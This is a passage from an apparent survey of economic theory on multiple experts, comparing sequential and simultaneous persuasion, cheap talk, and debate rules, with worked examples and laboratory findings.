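Whenever the two outcomes can be ranked by how informative they are, the last sender does at least as well in the sequential game as in the simultaneous one. Suppose the simultaneous outcome is more informative. On his turn, the last sender could have added a test that produced exactly that outcome, with nobody left to respond. He chose not to, so he must like the sequential outcome at least as well. Li and Norman find that earlier senders may gain or lose.

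They point out that this reverses a familiar result about firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other makes 3 and earns 9. The leader gains because its large output is already fixed when the follower decides, and the follower would rather have chosen at the same time. A sender who follows doesn't face this disadvantage, since he can always refine whatever the leader has revealed.

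### When experts cannot aim their tests

To split 2/3, Ana has to aim her test at the one result of Ben's that leaves the receiver at 2/3, without having seen that result. She can do this in the simultaneous model because each sender can correlate his test with the others' tests in any way. All the senders cut the same strips, described in the previous section, so if Ana correctly predicts which pieces Ben will label "2/3", she can cut only those.

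Two economists with the same data come fairly close to this, since each can predict the other's regression and design an analysis that bears on it. Two laboratories that run drug trials on separate patients don't, because chance affects each trial separately. Similarly, if Ben picks among several tests at random, Ana can't know which pieces to cut.

Senders can reveal more by speaking in turn than at once if they cannot freely correlate their tests or if they choose tests at random. In a 2018 example by Li and Norman, a second sender who chooses a test independently and at the same time leaves the receiver strictly less informed than a lone sender would. In the sequential game, adding a sender who moves first never has that effect. A second example from 2018 gives the same result when tests are freely correlated but senders choose them at random. In both examples, the simultaneous game also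 has a fully revealing equilibrium, so the receiver is worse off only if the senders settle on the less informative one.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's companion paper, *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), compares competing senders with colluding ones. Competition can raise or lower the amount of information revealed. It is sure not to lower it, whatever the senders' preferences, only if each sender can alone bring about any outcome more informative than what the others produce. Senders with independent tests generally can't do that.

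Independence does less damage when the senders' interests are directly opposed. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders who choose independent tests at the same time and whose payoffs always add up to a fixed total. They prove that, with two states, the receiver learns the truth in every equilibrium unless all the senders are indifferent to what she learns.

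For example, suppose the defence attorney's test always clears an innocent defendant but also clears a guilty one a third of the time. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the odds of guilt after a clearance are 1:7. The prosecutor can choose a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for one innocent defendant in seven. If a cleared defendant gets a "guilty" result, the odds rise to 1:1, and the judge convicts. All of the guilty and a seventh of the innocent are now convicted, so the prosecutor wins convictions in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent under full revelation.

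The prosecutor only had to make his own "guilty" result strong enough to outweigh a clearance from the attorney's test, without aiming at any particular result of that test. If the attorney's test clears any guilty defendants, however few, the prosecutor can exploit this with a test of the same kind, and the attorney can likewise exploit any doubt the prosecutor leaves. Each side can guarantee itself the payoff from full revelation by revealing everything, and in a zero-sum game neither can get more than that in equilibrium, so no doubt remains about whether the defendant is guilty.

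With more states, Ravindran and Cui require that, for each pair of states, at least one sender would care what more the receiver learned if she had narrowed the truth down to those two. They report that every equilibrium is fully revealing for a wider range of preferences when the senders choose at the same time than when they move in turn. A version of the result holds even if each sender has only one basic test and chooses how many times to repeat it, much as a company chooses the size of a trial. The result fails when senders have only a very limited choice of independent tests, and adding an opponent can then reduce the information the receiver gets.

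Any two senders who want different actions can be treated as playing a zero-sum game if the receiver has only two actions and the senders care only about which one she takes. This covers most verdicts and yes-or-no votes, but not the committee, whose advisers can agree on a pilot.

Velicheti, Bastopcu and Başar (2023), in *Value of Information in Games with Multiple Strategic Information Providers*, also do not assume free correlation. In their model, the state is a list of normally distributed numbers, and each party tries to minimize a squared error. They find that there can be several equilibria and that the receiver benefits when senders compete instead of cooperating. This supports using rival experts but does not show in what order they should move.

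### Committing first and speaking second

In Li and Norman's sequential game, senders commit to their tests in the order they speak. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (Su and Subramanian, 2022) separates the order of commitment from the order of speaking. In its example, a company must decide whether to use a patent and which manufacturing process to adopt. A university lab runs simulations, and a partner factory then does trial runs. The lab favours the patent and the factory favours the advanced process. Both must submit their plans in advance, and the factory can plan a different trial for each result the lab might report. The company can choose whose plan it receives first.

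Each sender in this model knows only part of the truth. In one of Su and Subramanian's examples, the state is a cell in a two-by-two grid. The first sender knows the row and wants the receiver to choose the top one. The second sender knows the column and wants her to choose the right one. Both are happy with the top right cell.

If the first speaker commits first, he reports "top" in two thirds of the cases where the truth is "bottom". He can do this because he expects the second speaker's report to move the receiver toward the top right cell. If the second speaker commits first, she can threaten to say "right" after every report of "top", whatever she knows. Her report would then give the receiver no information, and the receiver would choose a bottom cell if "top" were false as often as before, so the first speaker has to cut his false reports to half of the "bottom" cases. Su and Subramanian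 show that the order of commitment changes payoffs when the senders share an interest in some state and the second speaker can credibly make this kind of threat.

Committing early could also help Ana when she speaks last. If she could file a binding plan before Ben chose his test, and the plan was to leave the receiver at 2/3, Ben could rely on it and would no longer reveal everything. The receiver would learn less, so requiring the last speaker to commit first isn't always in the receiver's interest.

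### Competing senders in the laboratory

Wu and Ye ran their experiment on coloured balls with 197 students at the University of Arizona. Of these, 92 played with one sender and 105 with two, for 30 paid rounds each. To measure information, Wu and Ye calculated how often a receiver who reasoned perfectly would guess the colour correctly. This figure was 87.9 per cent with one sender and 95.6 per cent with two, compared with a predicted 100 per cent. Actual receivers guessed correctly 86 and 93 per cent of the time.

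Lone senders chose the noisy detector in 66 per cent of rounds, and first senders who faced an opponent chose it in 48 per cent. First senders' use of the perfect detector was about ten percentage points higher than lone senders', but with only seven sessions of each game this could be chance. When the noisy detector showed "red", 56 per cent of second senders chose their own noisy detector, which was the best response. If the two detectors then disagreed, receivers correctly guessed blue 77 per cent of the time.

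The second sender's own test accounted for 73 per cent of the gain in information. That share fell to 50 per cent when Wu and Ye excluded first senders who went without a detector in more than two of the last ten rounds, which suggested they had not understood the game. An opponent's presence may therefore make the first sender more candid than the full results suggest.

The experiment compared one sender with two, and the two always moved in the same order, with the second seeing the first one's detector and result, so it doesn't test speaking order. Wu and Ye leave a simultaneous version to future work, but they calculate what theory predicts for it. The second sender always does at least as well with his noisy detector as with his perfect one. If he uses the noisy one, the first sender should choose the perfect detector and reveal the colour, just as he should when he moves first.

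In this game, any difference between the two procedures would have to come from players' mistakes. An experiment on the strategic effect of order would need senders who could reach a compromise, like the committee's advisers. Theory predicts that the advisers' committee will learn nothing, something or everything, depending only on who sees whose report.

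## Advisers whose claims cannot be checked

The senders in the last two sections ran tests that the receiver could inspect, but a minister who asks two officials how large a budget should be often has only their word. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies this kind of advice by adding a second adviser to a cheap-talk model. Both advisers know the right answer, and they speak in turn. Neither can prove anything, and everyone knows which way each is biased.

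### Budgets and biases

In the model, the right decision is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the receiver at first thinks every value equally likely. She chooses a number *y* and loses (*y* − θ)². An adviser with bias *b* loses (*y* − θ − *b*)², so he wants her to choose θ + *b*.

Suppose the minister's budget can be anything from 0 to 12 million dollars. The spender, an official with a bias of +1/12, always wants 1 million more than the minister would choose if she knew the facts. The saver, with a bias of −1/12, always wants 1 million less. Neither wants to push the budget as far as possible. If the right budget is 5 million, the spender wants 6 million and would rather have 5 million than 8 million.

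Crawford and Sobel showed that the spender can credibly report only a range if the minister consults no one else. With this bias, he can at best say whether the right budget is below or above 4 million, and she then chooses the middle of that range, 2 million or 8 million. When the right budget is exactly 4 million, he wants 5 million, which is halfway between her two choices, so he doesn't mind which report he gives. On the scale from 0 to 1, her average loss is 1/36, or about 0.028.

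Adding the saver reduces the loss to 0.016. The spender speaks first and says whether the right budget is below 2.67 million. If it isn't, the saver says whether it is above 9.33 million. The minister chooses 1.33 million if the spender says yes, 10.67 million if the saver says yes, and 6 million otherwise. At the lower boundary the spender wants 3.67 million, halfway between 1.33 and 6, and at the upper boundary the saver wants 8.33 million, halfway between 6 and 10.67. The minister can believe the spender when he says that a small budget will do and the saver when he says that a large one is necessary, so each official reports on that end of the scale.

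### Two advisers who lean the same way

Krishna and Morgan prove that when two advisers speak in turn and are biased in the same direction, as two spenders are, the decision-maker does no better than she would by asking only the less biased one. Near any boundary between a low range and a high one, the first spender is tempted to report the high range, and the second will agree if he would also prefer the larger budget. Reports near the boundary are truthful only if at least one spender would refuse to exaggerate, and the less biased one has the stronger reason to refuse. The ranges must therefore be as wide as if the minister had asked only him.

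For the same reason, two spenders who speak in turn can't reveal the exact figure. If the minister believed exact figures, the first spender would slightly overstate the true one, and the second would hear the overstated figure and confirm it.

If the two file separate reports at the same time, the minister can take the lower of their figures. A spender who exaggerates alone then changes nothing, and one who understates gets a smaller budget than he wants, so both may as well tell the truth. The rule works only if the two don't agree on a figure beforehand, since together they could each add a million.

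Filing at the same time can also produce full revelation when the advisers lean in opposite directions. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, reports that Krishna and Morgan showed in a companion paper on legislatures that this is possible unless the conflict of interest is large. The minister adopts the figure the spender and the saver agree on. If the spender's figure is higher than the saver's, she can't tell which lied, so she chooses a budget that would punish either. A budget of zero usually does this, but if the spender's figure is below 2 million, she chooses 12 million.

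A minister who hears 6 million from one official and 6.1 million from the other seems unlikely to set the budget at zero. The theory permits this response because the officials never disagree in equilibrium, and a receiver may believe anything after an event that the equilibrium rules out.

### How the second adviser disciplines the first

When the spender speaks first and the saver second, the receiver in Krishna and Morgan's model follows a more reasonable rule. She accepts the first adviser's claim unless the second objects, and she ignores any objection that is *self-serving*, meaning that the second adviser would want her to act on it even if the first had told the truth.

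Suppose the spender says 7 million. If 7 is right, the saver wants 6, and he would prefer anything between 5 and 7 to 7. The minister therefore ignores him if he names a figure in that range. If he names 5 million or less, she adopts his figure, because he would gain nothing from it if 7 were right.

If the right budget is 6 million and the spender exaggerates, the saver names 5, the figure he wants. The spender then gets 5 but could have had 6 by telling the truth. A smaller exaggeration also fails. If the right budget is 6.5 million and the spender says 7, the saver would most like 5.5, but the minister would ignore that figure, so the saver names 5, which he prefers to 7. A truthful claim of 7 draws no objection, because the saver is no better off with 5 than with 7.

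The rule fails at the bottom of the scale, because a valid objection must be at least 2 million below the spender's claim and no budget can be below zero. If the right budget is 0.5 million and the spender says 1.5 million, the saver cannot make a valid objection. Krishna and Morgan prove that full revelation is never an equilibrium when two biased advisers each speak once, in turn. For opposed advisers, the reason is this lack of room for an objection at one end of the scale.

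The minister can still learn most of the information. If the right budget is below 2 million, the spender says only that, and the minister chooses 1 million. If it is above 2 million, the spender names the exact figure and the saver does not dispute it.

| Procedure | Average loss (scale 0 to 1) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | $3.5 million |
| Spender alone | 0.028 | $2.0 million |
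| Spender, then saver, three ranges | 0.016 | $1.5 million |
| Spender, then saver, self-serving rule | 0.0004 | $0.2 million |
| Both at once, full revelation | 0 | 0 |

The typical error is the square root of the average loss, converted into dollars. The last three rows describe possible equilibria. The same procedures also have worse equilibria, including one in which the minister ignores whatever she hears.

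### Why the moderate should speak second

The range that stays hidden is twice as wide as the second adviser's bias, so his bias matters more than the first adviser's. If the second adviser is an extremist, with a bias of at least half the scale, he is no use as a check on the first. A saver who always wants 6 million less than the right amount would welcome almost any cut from a truthful figure, so nearly every objection he could make is self-serving.

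If the moderate spender speaks first and this extreme saver second, the minister does no better than with the spender alone, and her loss is 0.028. If the extreme saver speaks first, the spender can correct him whenever he names too low a figure. The minister then remains uncertain only about budgets above 10 million, where the spender has no room to object, and her loss falls to 0.0004. Two opposed extremists reveal nothing in either order, because the first is too biased to be believed without a check, which the second can't provide.

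In intermediate cases, two advisers can inform the decision-maker together although neither could alone. An official who wants 4 million more than the right amount can tell the minister nothing by himself, because a single adviser whose bias is a quarter of the scale or more cannot report anything credibly. If a saver who wants 4 million less than the right amount speaks after him, the official can reveal the right amount exactly whenever it is above 8 million.

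Before anyone learns the facts, all three parties would choose the same order. A rational minister is right on average, so an adviser's expected loss equals hers plus the square of his own bias, which the order doesn't affect. So the extreme saver, like the minister, does better when he speaks first. An adviser may want a different order once he knows the right budget, but people write procedural rules before then, when the parties in this model agree on who should have the last word. In Li and Norman's example, by contrast, Ana and Ben agreed on the order that was worst for the receiver.

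### A reply by the first adviser

Krishna and Morgan's best-known result concerns a third turn, in which the first adviser answers the second. If the biases are opposed and |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| is at most 1/2, the reply makes full revelation possible. The spender and the saver meet this condition, since the sizes of their biases add up to 1/6. The following plans achieve full revelation.

1. The spender opens. If the right budget is 6 million or more, he names it. If it is less, he says only that it is less than 6 million.
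2. If the spender named a figure, the saver may accept it or name one at least 2 million lower, which the minister adopts. She ignores smaller cuts, and she ignores anything the spender says in reply.
3. If the spender said "less than 6 million", the saver names the figure. If he names 6 million or more, the minister adopts it at once, because a saver has no reason to overstate.
4. If the saver names less than 6 million, the spender may accept that or name a figure at least 2 million higher, which the minister adopts. She ignores smaller increases.

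With only two turns, small budgets were the problem because the saver had no room to object by proposing a lower figure. With three turns, the officials swap roles for small budgets, so the saver makes the claim and the spender, who has plenty of room to propose a higher figure, checks it. If the right budget is 3 million and the saver says 2 million, the spender replies with 4 million, the figure the spender wants. The saver then ends up further from his own goal than if he had told the truth.

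The spender also can't gain by claiming that the right budget is small when it is large. If the right figure is 9 million and he says "less than 6", the saver names 8, and the minister adopts it.

The saver can object to a claim only if the scale extends at least 2|*b*₂| below it, and the spender only if the scale extends at least 2|*b*₁| above it. Every budget can be checked from one side or the other as long as these two distances together fit on the scale, which is why the limit is 1/2.

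Extra turns add nothing when senders choose tests freely. When claims cannot be checked, however, the minister can rely on one adviser's claim only as far as the other adviser is able to contradict it. A right of reply helps because each adviser then speaks after the other, which gives the minister both speaking orders in one procedure. It does not help when the advisers lean the same way. If two advisers both favour more spending and the first exaggerates slightly, both are glad to let the exaggeration stand, however many turns remain.

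### How much the minister has to know

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that two officials and a minister would find it. The plans above also require the minister to know each official's bias exactly.

Suppose she thinks the saver wants 1 million less than she would, but he really wants 1.5 million less. When the spender truthfully says 7 million, the saver prefers a budget of 5 million to one of 7 million. He objects, she believes him, and the budget is 2 million too low. If she instead thinks he wants 1.5 million less when he really wants 1 million less, she accepts an objection only if it is at least 3 million below the spender's claim. The spender can then exaggerate by up to half a million before the saver gains by objecting.

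Both officials also have to know the right budget exactly. In *Essays on Information Economics*, Glynia (2022) gives each adviser a slightly inaccurate reading. The two readings then almost never match, so the second adviser's disagreement no longer proves that the first one lied, and full revelation becomes impossible when the advisers speak in sequence. Glynia widens the band of objections that the receiver ignores, to allow for honest differences, and finds an equilibrium that still reveals everything the first adviser observed. This equilibrium requires the advisers to have opposed biases and the receiver to know how the errors arise. If the receiver knows only that the readings are close to the truth, the prospects for revelation are worse. Glynia cites a 2017 result by Lu that the equilibria that survive such uncertainty resemble those with a single adviser.

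### When each adviser knows something different

In *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, Austen-Smith (1993) had already compared the two procedures and favoured consulting in sequence. In his model, a legislature refers a bill to two specialist committees, either jointly or one after the other. The committees have noisy information, whereas Krishna and Morgan's advisers share the same perfect information. In *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts*, Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura (2025) summarise his finding that a single committee can sometimes be fully honest where two committees consulted at once cannot.

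In a small example of this, a programme has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at first, and each of two advisers has seen the result of a different pilot. One success makes the receiver's best estimate 2/3, and one failure makes it 1/3. With both results, the estimate is 3/4 after two successes, 1/2 after one success and one failure, and 1/4 after two failures.

A lone adviser who saw a failure but reports a success raises the estimate by 1/3. Because this can overshoot the estimate he wants, lying benefits him only if his bias is above 1/6. If a second adviser reports honestly at the same time, each report carries less weight. The same lie then raises the estimate by only 1/4, so it benefits the first adviser once his bias is above 1/8.

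Suppose the receiver asks the second adviser only if the first reports a failure. If the first adviser falsely reports a success, he raises her estimate by 1/3 but also keeps her from learning about the second pilot, which he would have liked her to know about. He stays honest with a bias of up to 3/16. If his bias is between 1/6 and 3/16 and the second adviser's is at most 1/8, he can be honest when the two speak in turn but not when they speak at once. The receiver can let the first report determine whether she asks the second adviser only if she consults them in sequence.

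The two rankings are therefore compatible. When advisers know the same thing, the receiver can catch a lie by comparing their simultaneous reports. The comparison is much less useful when they know different things, because an honest disagreement then looks the same as a lie.

### Several issues and unknown biases

Many decisions have more than one part, so opposed advisers can compromise. In Miura's example, two experts disagree about the total tax on alcohol, but both may be pleased with a wine tax below the socially best level and a whisky tax above it. If the first expert proposes this package, the second has no wish to object, and Krishna and Morgan's rule fails.

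Miura repairs it by making the receiver ignore more objections. He proves that, with two issues and no limits on the scale, advisers who speak in turn can reveal everything if and only if their biases are opposed. For advisers who report at once, Miura cites a result by Battaglini that full revelation is possible unless the two are biased in exactly the same direction. The condition on the advisers' biases is therefore again stricter when they speak in turn. *Sequential cheap talks* (Kawai, 2015) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full revelation when advisers speak in turn on several issues. According to Glynia, Kawai's approach suits a receiver who can choose something that neither adviser recommended, whereas Miura's receiver picks one of the two recommendations.

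If advisers' biases are private, the receiver can't tell which objections are self-serving. Ming Li's *Advice from Multiple Experts* gives an example with two perfectly informed experts whose biases are private. In that example, simultaneous reports convey the most information and sequential reports somewhat less. A hierarchy, in which the second expert can only pass on or block the first one's message, conveys the least, though it still does moderately well given that the receiver gets only one message.

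Le Quement and colleagues study a shopper who reads product reviews one at a time, each of which takes a little effort to read. Some reviewers are honest and others only want to raise sales, and the shopper can't tell which are which. The reviewers write without seeing each other's reviews, so only the reading is sequential.

In equilibrium, an honest reviewer reports roughly how good the product is, and a biased one always gives the top rating. The shopper keeps reading as long as she sees top ratings and stops at the first lower one, which she takes to be honest. A biased reviewer near the front is therefore tempted to give the second-highest rating, because she will believe it and stop reading before any later reviewer can expose him. A biased reviewer near the end has less reason to do this, because fewer later reviews could contradict him.

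Only one reviewer can be last, but the website can randomise the order so that no reviewer knows his position. Le Quement and colleagues show that the best order for the shopper is always partly random, even if the website knows which reviewers are more reliable. Randomising helps her because a reviewer has less reason to pre-empt later speakers with a lie when he may be last himself.

### What people do in the laboratory

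Krishna and Morgan's model predicts that, when advisers speak in turn, a second opinion can help only if the advisers' biases are opposed. Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, varied the number of advisers and the size and direction of their biases in a sequential game with paid subjects. Decision-makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether the biases were opposed or aligned. The advisers seem to have exaggerated in their preferred direction, and decision-makers corrected for it. Even with one adviser, this worked better than equilibrium theory predicts, so a second had less to add.

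Simultaneous advice has also worked less well than theory predicts. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, had two oppositely biased advisers report at once to a receiver who was free to choose any policy. Under the fully revealing equilibrium, the size of the biases shouldn't matter, but receivers earned significantly less when the biases were larger. They also did no better than receivers with one adviser. Receivers with a single recommendation tended to follow it, which kept them from very bad mistakes, while those with two conflicting recommendations often ignored both.

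Exaggeration also appeared when Minozzi and Woon (2016) gave two simultaneous advisers private biases, and it grew over time until communication broke down. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, used decisions with several dimensions, for which full revelation is a robust equilibrium. Their subjects reached full revelation in particular settings, but partial revelation was the norm.

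*Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication* (2020) compared simultaneous and sequential messages in an experiment with 92 students. Both senders knew which of two payoff tables applied, and both gained if the receiver guessed wrong. In theory, the receiver learns nothing from the messages under either procedure. The senders agreed in 51.4 per cent of simultaneous rounds and 46.4 per cent of sequential ones. When they agreed, their messages were true 58.2 per cent of the time in simultaneous rounds and 54.5 per cent in sequential ones. In the sequential game, first senders told the truth exactly half the time. Second senders told the truth 58.9 per cent of the time after a lie and 54 per cent after a true message.

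The paper advises a receiver to prefer simultaneous messages or, if the senders must speak in turn, to ignore the first and follow the second. The evidence for this is thin. The students played in only 23 groups, and even the 58.2 per cent figure was not quite statistically different from 50 per cent at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.054). When receivers could choose the procedure, they picked simultaneous messages slightly more often, but chance could easily explain the difference.

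## A debate with time for only two arguments

A debater who can prove every point he makes may still lack the time to make them all. Li and Norman gave such limits as one of the few good reasons for allowing replies. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a listener who has time for only two arguments. They find that she errs least often when one debater argues and the other replies. When disclosure is unlimited, simultaneous speech usually does at least as well as speaking in turn.

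### Five points, two arguments

The listener has to choose between two debaters. Five equally important points each favour one debater or the other. She wants to choose the debater favoured by the majority of points, but she doesn't know which points favour whom. Both debaters know, and each wants to win whatever the truth is.

In this model of verifiable disclosure, a debater may prove points that favour him but may not raise those that favour his opponent. Each of the five points can favour either side, so there are 2⁵ = 32 states. If the listener had time for three arguments, she could ask one debater for three and choose his side if he produced them, but with time for only two, she will sometimes be wrong.

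She can choose the procedure and the *persuasion rule*, which determines the winner for every combination of arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that gives the wrong winner in the fewest states. The percentages below assume all 32 states are equally likely.

| Procedure | Wrong outcomes under the best rule | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 of 32 | 12.5% |
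| Each debater gives one, at the same time | 5 of 32 | 15.6% |
| One debater argues, the other replies | 3 of 32 | 9.4% |

Under the best rule for each procedure, all of these errors occur in the 20 states where the points divide three to two.

With one speaker, the listener can reduce mistakes by sorting the points into two groups, 1–2–3 and 4–5, and requiring both arguments to come from the same group. A speaker with three points always has two in one group, so he never loses when he deserves to win. A speaker with only two points wins wrongly if they share a group, as four of the ten possible pairs do. If the listener accepted any two arguments, the speaker would win wrongly in all ten cases.

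For simultaneous speech, one of the best rules arranges the points in a circle, with 5 next to 1. The second debater wins if his point is next to the first debater's. Suppose the first debater has points 1 and 2, and the second has 3, 4 and 5. The second should win, but he has to raise 5 against 1 or 3 against 2, and he doesn't know which point the first debater will raise. Both have to guess, so each wins half the time. This happens in ten states, so the rule produces five errors on average.

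Letting the second debater see the first argument would end the guessing, but the circle rule would still produce five errors. A second debater with only points 3 and 5 could then answer any opening from an opponent with 1, 2 and 4, who deserves to win. To gain from the new procedure, the listener must also change which replies count.

### The best rule for argument and reply

Glazer and Rubinstein give the following rule, under which the first debater wins unless the second proves one of the points in the middle column.

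| First debater's argument | Replies that win for the second debater | Replies that lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the first debater has points 1, 4 and 5, and so deserves to win. If he opens with 1 or 4, the second debater replies with 2 and wins. The first debater therefore opens with 5, which only 1 or 4 would answer, and wins because the second debater has neither. If the first debater had only 1 and 3, the second debater would deserve to win, and could do so by answering 1 with 2 or 3 with 4.

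The rule fails when the first debater has points 1 and 2 and the second has 3, 4 and 5. The first opens with 1. Only 2 would answer it, and the first debater has that point too, so the second loses despite having the majority. The same thing happens when the first debater has only 3 and 4. In the third error, the first debater has 1, 3 and 5 but loses, because the second can answer 1 with 2, and either 3 or 5 with 4.

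Speaking last is no advantage under this rule, since the first debater wins in 17 of the 32 states, one more than he deserves. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for argument and reply produces fewer than three errors. Letting the listener decide, after hearing the first argument, which debater should give the second doesn't help.

### What a reply gives away

The listener learns from which points the debaters choose to make. If she only counted arguments, almost every debate would end in a one-one tie and leave her no better informed.

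Suppose the first debater opens with 1 and the second replies with 3. A reply of 2 would have won, so the second debater must not have had that point. The listener therefore knows that 1 and 2 favour the first debater and 3 favours the second. Points 4 and 5 could go either way, so the first debater has the majority with probability 3/4. A reply of 4 or 5 would have been even worse for the second debater. In the equilibrium Glazer and Rubinstein describe, a debater with no winning reply gives his lowest-numbered point, so the listener would infer that 1, 2 and 3 all favour the first debater.

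If the reply is 2, she also learns from the opening. If the first debater had an argument that his opponent couldn't answer, he would have opened with it, so she puts the probability that he deserves to win at only 0.2.

Glazer and Rubinstein relate this to the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation take more from a remark than its literal content because they assume the speaker is trying to be helpful. They point out in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that this assumption makes no sense in a debate. The listener can assume instead that each debater chose the argument that served him best.

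The best rule also violates the *debate consistency* principle, which says that if one point beats another when raised first, it should also beat it when raised in reply. Under the best rule, the first speaker wins if the debaters raise points 1 and 3, and the second speaker wins if they raise points 4 and 5, whichever point he raised.

Every rule with only three errors violates the principle. Five points make ten pairs, and a consistent rule has exactly one winning reply for each pair, or ten in all. A rule with three errors has at most eight, so in at least two pairs neither point is a winning reply to the other. An argument's strength can depend on what it answers, even when all the points are equally important and unrelated.

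### Bangkok, Manila and the days of the week

To see whether people share this intuition, Glazer and Rubinstein surveyed students at Tel Aviv University. In one question, the student is arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and an opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it has improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City but has time to mention only one. Of 38 students, 50 per cent chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 per cent. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of 62 students chose Brussels.

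These students may have thought that nearby cities tend to be alike, which would make Manila better evidence about Bangkok's region. A second question was meant to rule out this explanation. In it, two people disagree about which of two television channels is better, and an expert has reported on each weekday separately. One person cites Tuesday's report, and the other can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 per cent of 58 students chose Wednesday's. In a later question, one person praises the musician on the far left of a band. About 66 per cent chose to respond by criticising the musician next to him rather than the one fourth from the left.

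The students seem to have felt that skipping the nearest reply would look like a concession. But they said only which reply they would use, so their answers don't show that listeners infer a concession. Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested listeners more directly, though with one sender and no replies. The sender could show a maximum of either one or three pieces of evidence, and in some treatments chose them from a pool of 10 or 50. Listeners knew the size of the pool and became more sceptical as it grew. Their guesses were still too favourable to the sender, so people seem to make some allowance for what a speaker left out, but too little.

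### Whether a listener could use the rule

A listener who understood the rule would not regret following it, even though it looks arbitrary, because the side it picks is always at least as likely as the other to have the majority, given how the debaters behave. Glazer and Rubinstein prove in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006) that, with a single speaker, every optimal rule has this no-regret property.

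However, the same debate has other equilibria, one of which seems more natural. In it, the first debater raises the first point on the list that favours him, and the second replies with the next one that favours him. The listener assumes that any point a debater skipped favours his opponent, and she chooses the first debater unless most of the points she has worked out favour the second. This produces seven errors. For example, if only points 1 and 2 favour the first debater, he opens with 1 and his opponent replies with 3. She correctly infers that 2 favours the first debater, then wrongly chooses him by two points to one. She makes fewer errors only if all three people expect the odder rule.

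Glazer and Rubinstein think real debating rules have to be easy to state in ordinary language. In the example of the five capitals, people might say that an argument about a Far Eastern city needs a reply about another Far Eastern city, and that an argument about any other city needs a reply about a city outside the Far East. This rule also makes seven errors, and no other debating rule that uses only those two categories does better. Requiring a single speaker to give two cities from the same category produces only four errors. The second debater has a large advantage under the Far East rule, winning in 21 of the 32 states.

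If the five points lie in a line and the rule can mention only neighbours, requiring a neighbouring reply leads to five errors, the same number as asking a single speaker for two neighbouring points. The reply's advantage in the main result therefore depends on a rule that people are unlikely to come up with on their own. It also depends on both debaters knowing all five points, because a debater who overlooked the best reply would seem to be conceding it.

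### Claims that an opponent can refute

Replies are much more useful if debaters may claim more than they prove. Suppose the first debater names three points that he says favour him, and the second wins only if he proves that one of them doesn't. If most points favour the first debater, he can name three that do. Otherwise, at least one of his claims is false, and his opponent refutes it. Glazer and Rubinstein note that this procedure always leads to the right decision, even though the listener sees proof of at most one point. They set it aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments.

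*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a listener who hears only one debater and must check his claims herself. In one example, a speaker claims that at least two of three points favour him, and she can check only one. Her best procedure is to have him name two and check one of them at random. If only one point favours him, she wrongly accepts his claim half the time, and her overall error rate is 3/16, or about 19 per cent. An opponent who knew the facts would point out the false claim, and she would make no errors.

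### Debates with more evidence

The five-point example could be a special case, but Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a general model in which each side has a limited set of arguments it can truthfully make. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. One has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but each may submit only 4.

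The economist with 32 cases has 35,960 possible sets of four, while the other has only 70, and the politician can exploit this difference. For each economist, she marks about one in 220 of the possible sets at random, and she announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. If both submit marked sets, the winner is whichever economist she picked at random in advance for that pair of sets. The stronger economist can expect about 162 marked sets and can usually find one that beats any set the other could submit. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035 per cent of the time.

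The economists in this example submit their cases at the same time, so a lopsided dispute may not need a reply. But each economist has to know what the other could submit, and the politician has to commit to a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. If the economists don't know each other's evidence, she can rank all possible submissions at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. This raises the error rate to about 0.2 per cent. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of possible arguments grows.

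### When one side is easier to explain

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that all points take equally long to make. *When do simple policies win?* (Levy and Razin, 2010) drops this assumption and finds that scarce attention favours simple policies over complex ones, especially when the sides take turns. Its model has no correct answer. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) describes a case in which the decision-maker has two slots of attention. The simple policy needs one slot and the complex policy needs both. Both sides bid for the slots and pay their bids whether they win or lose.

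If the slots come up one at a time, the complex side gives up immediately, so the simple policy always wins. Losing the first slot would end the contest, and winning it would lead to a bidding war for the second that wiped out any expected gain. If the sides bid for both slots at the same time, the simple policy wins three times in four. This result assumes that each side would rather see the other's policy adopted than have no decision.

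Taking turns can therefore help the side with the simpler case, regardless of its merits. More time can reverse this. Blanchenay reports that if there are more than three slots and the decision-maker nearly always prefers the complex policy once she understands both, the complex policy wins more often than the simple one, and it wins more often when the sides take turns than when they argue simultaneously. The published version, *When do simple policies win?* (2011), finds that the simple policy keeps an advantage even when there is just enough time to explain both. That advantage shrinks only when attention is fairly plentiful and the complex case is very persuasive.

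## Experts who share the same facts

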